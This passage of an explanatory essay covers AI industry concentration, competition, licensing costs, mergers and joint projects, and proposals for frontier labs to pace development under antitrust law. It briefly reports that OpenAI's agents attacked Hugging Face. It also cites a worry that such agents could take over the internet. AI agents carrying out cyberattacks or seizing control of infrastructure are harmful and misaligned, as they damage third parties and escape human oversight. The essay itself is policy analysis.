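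Political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman went further in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023). They argued that technology companies already exercise powers once reserved for states, and that governments should include them in international negotiations on AI. Suleyman was running Inflection at the time, so he was in effect asking for a seat for companies like his own. The proposal is practical, since only the developers know what their models are doing, but it would also give a few unelected executives a formal say over rules for everyone.

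Concentration also makes a single fault more damaging. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A fault in an AI model that most hospitals and banks relied on could do much more harm.

### Whether competition disciplines the industry

Some opponents of regulation say that the AI market is crowded and that customers will leave careless companies. This is partly true of applications, since a clinic that dislikes its note-taking software can choose another product. But customers punish only the faults they notice and suffer from. An employer may be happy with a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants, because the harm falls on the applicants, who aren't paying for the tool.

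Frontier developers compete hard too. None keeps the lead for long, and open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expects the other developers to struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which would weaken this competition. Even if he is wrong, competition may not make developers safer, because customers can't see how well a developer protects its weights, and the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from it.

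Customers have less choice further down the supply chain. A customer with a large system can't quickly move it to another cloud company, and developers have hardly any alternative to TSMC for the most advanced chips. Some companies also own part of an apparent rival. Microsoft sells its own AI products but owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Competition therefore does most to keep prices low and quality high for applications and models, and much less to prevent harm to third parties.

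### Licences, mergers and joint projects

Governments can change the structure of the industry, sometimes without meaning to. Licensing adds a fixed cost, which large companies can bear most easily. If the tests, reports and outside evaluations needed for a licence cost $10 million per model, they would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but about 70 per cent to the $14 million run that reaches 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. Such duties would do little to protect Anthropic from new competitors if the threshold were high enough to cover only companies that could easily afford them, but a great deal if they applied to every start-up that trains a model.

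Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging AI teams to merge, but merger control usually keeps companies apart. AI Now wants stricter merger control and more separation between the layers of the industry, so that a cloud company can't favour its own models. Companies can sometimes combine without one buying the other. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, the British competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but did no serious harm to competition. Competition authorities consider whether a merger will raise prices or weaken innovation, but they generally have no duty to consider how it affects the risk of a disaster.

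A joint project would most directly reduce the number of racing teams. OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A project run by several governments could also give the public a say. A purely national project could instead reduce safety. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI at or above human level. In the racing model's terms, such a programme might reduce the number of American teams but increase the enmity between the United States and China.

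### The proposals to pace the frontier

Companies could instead stay separate and agree to slow down. In 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman said that companies might have to pace development, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). The article describes the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off cooperating but each does better by cheating.

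In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that within six to twelve months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

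On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date, and that the company kept releasing products. Embedded evaluators could help verify such delays, but thezvi writes that laboratories are not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

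The racing model suggests that evaluators should take some care over what they tell a company's rivals. Telling rivals that Anthropic had kept its promise would be safer than telling them how capable its next model is.

**Who would have to agree.** Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto. Together with Anthropic, their companies are four of the five American developers with the most capable models. Meta is the fifth. But supporting the idea doesn't mean they agreed to a plan. Musk's whole reply, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, was "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to anything specific. When Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

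**What competition law allows.** Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under a test called the rule of reason. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that the court won't consider their justification. These include plain agreements between competitors to limit output, which a pact to delay new models closely resembles.

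*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four ways to stop work on models that fail safety tests. Felstead assesses their legal risk:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but a pause by one company achieves little.
- Developers agree to pause together. A court might treat this as a limit on output and condemn it without considering safety.
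- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure can still halt another's work.
- The law requires the pause. Obeying a law is not a conspiracy, so the problem largely disappears.

The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pact work would also be evidence that it exists. Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect the public. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court.

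Officials have been more relaxed, perhaps because they were mostly discussing safety cooperation in general. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The article suggests a 2014 federal statement on sharing information about cyber threats as a model, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace or release dates. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing protection for joint research is partial.

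AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, answered that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

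Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, does not name them. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Guidance seems the better choice for sharing test results and warnings, but it might not be enough for an agreement to slow down, because it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs.

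Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that they illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The companies' praise for the same essay is weak evidence of a pact, but the case shows that companies face legal risk even if federal officials take no action. An American exemption would not protect them in the EU, where the law specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development".

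The four Chinese developers with the most capable models would be outside an American pact. Suppose they are six months behind. If the Americans halved their speed and the Chinese kept theirs, the Chinese would catch up in a year. They might take longer, because they learn from the leaders' models and research, which would advance more slowly, or less time if they hired researchers impatient with the delay. Anthropic's six weeks are about a third of a four-month lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips so that the Americans can slow down without losing their lead. That position makes sense for an American company, but it gives China little reason to join. China's Global Times called his September proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

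A law like the one Amodei now proposes would bind Meta as well and largely avoid the antitrust problem. But it would not bind Chinese developers in China, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers could settle some of this by finding out how much time developers save by skipping precautions, whether the cost of a licence keeps newcomers out, and how quickly Chinese developers catch up when American ones slow down. The answers would show whether the racing model's assumptions are realistic and how long a pact could last before outsiders overtook its members.

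People could agree on all of these facts and still disagree about policy because their values differ. Suppose that reducing the number of frontier developers from nine to two would halve the risk of a catastrophe. Some people would accept that, while others would think it too dangerous to give two companies so much power. People might also disagree about how much delay to accept for a lower risk of disaster. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and slower progress in AI could mean that other patients miss a cure in the same way.

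Who should decide how fast AI develops is a separate question from how fast it should develop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. One could hold that view even if Amodei had chosen the right speed.
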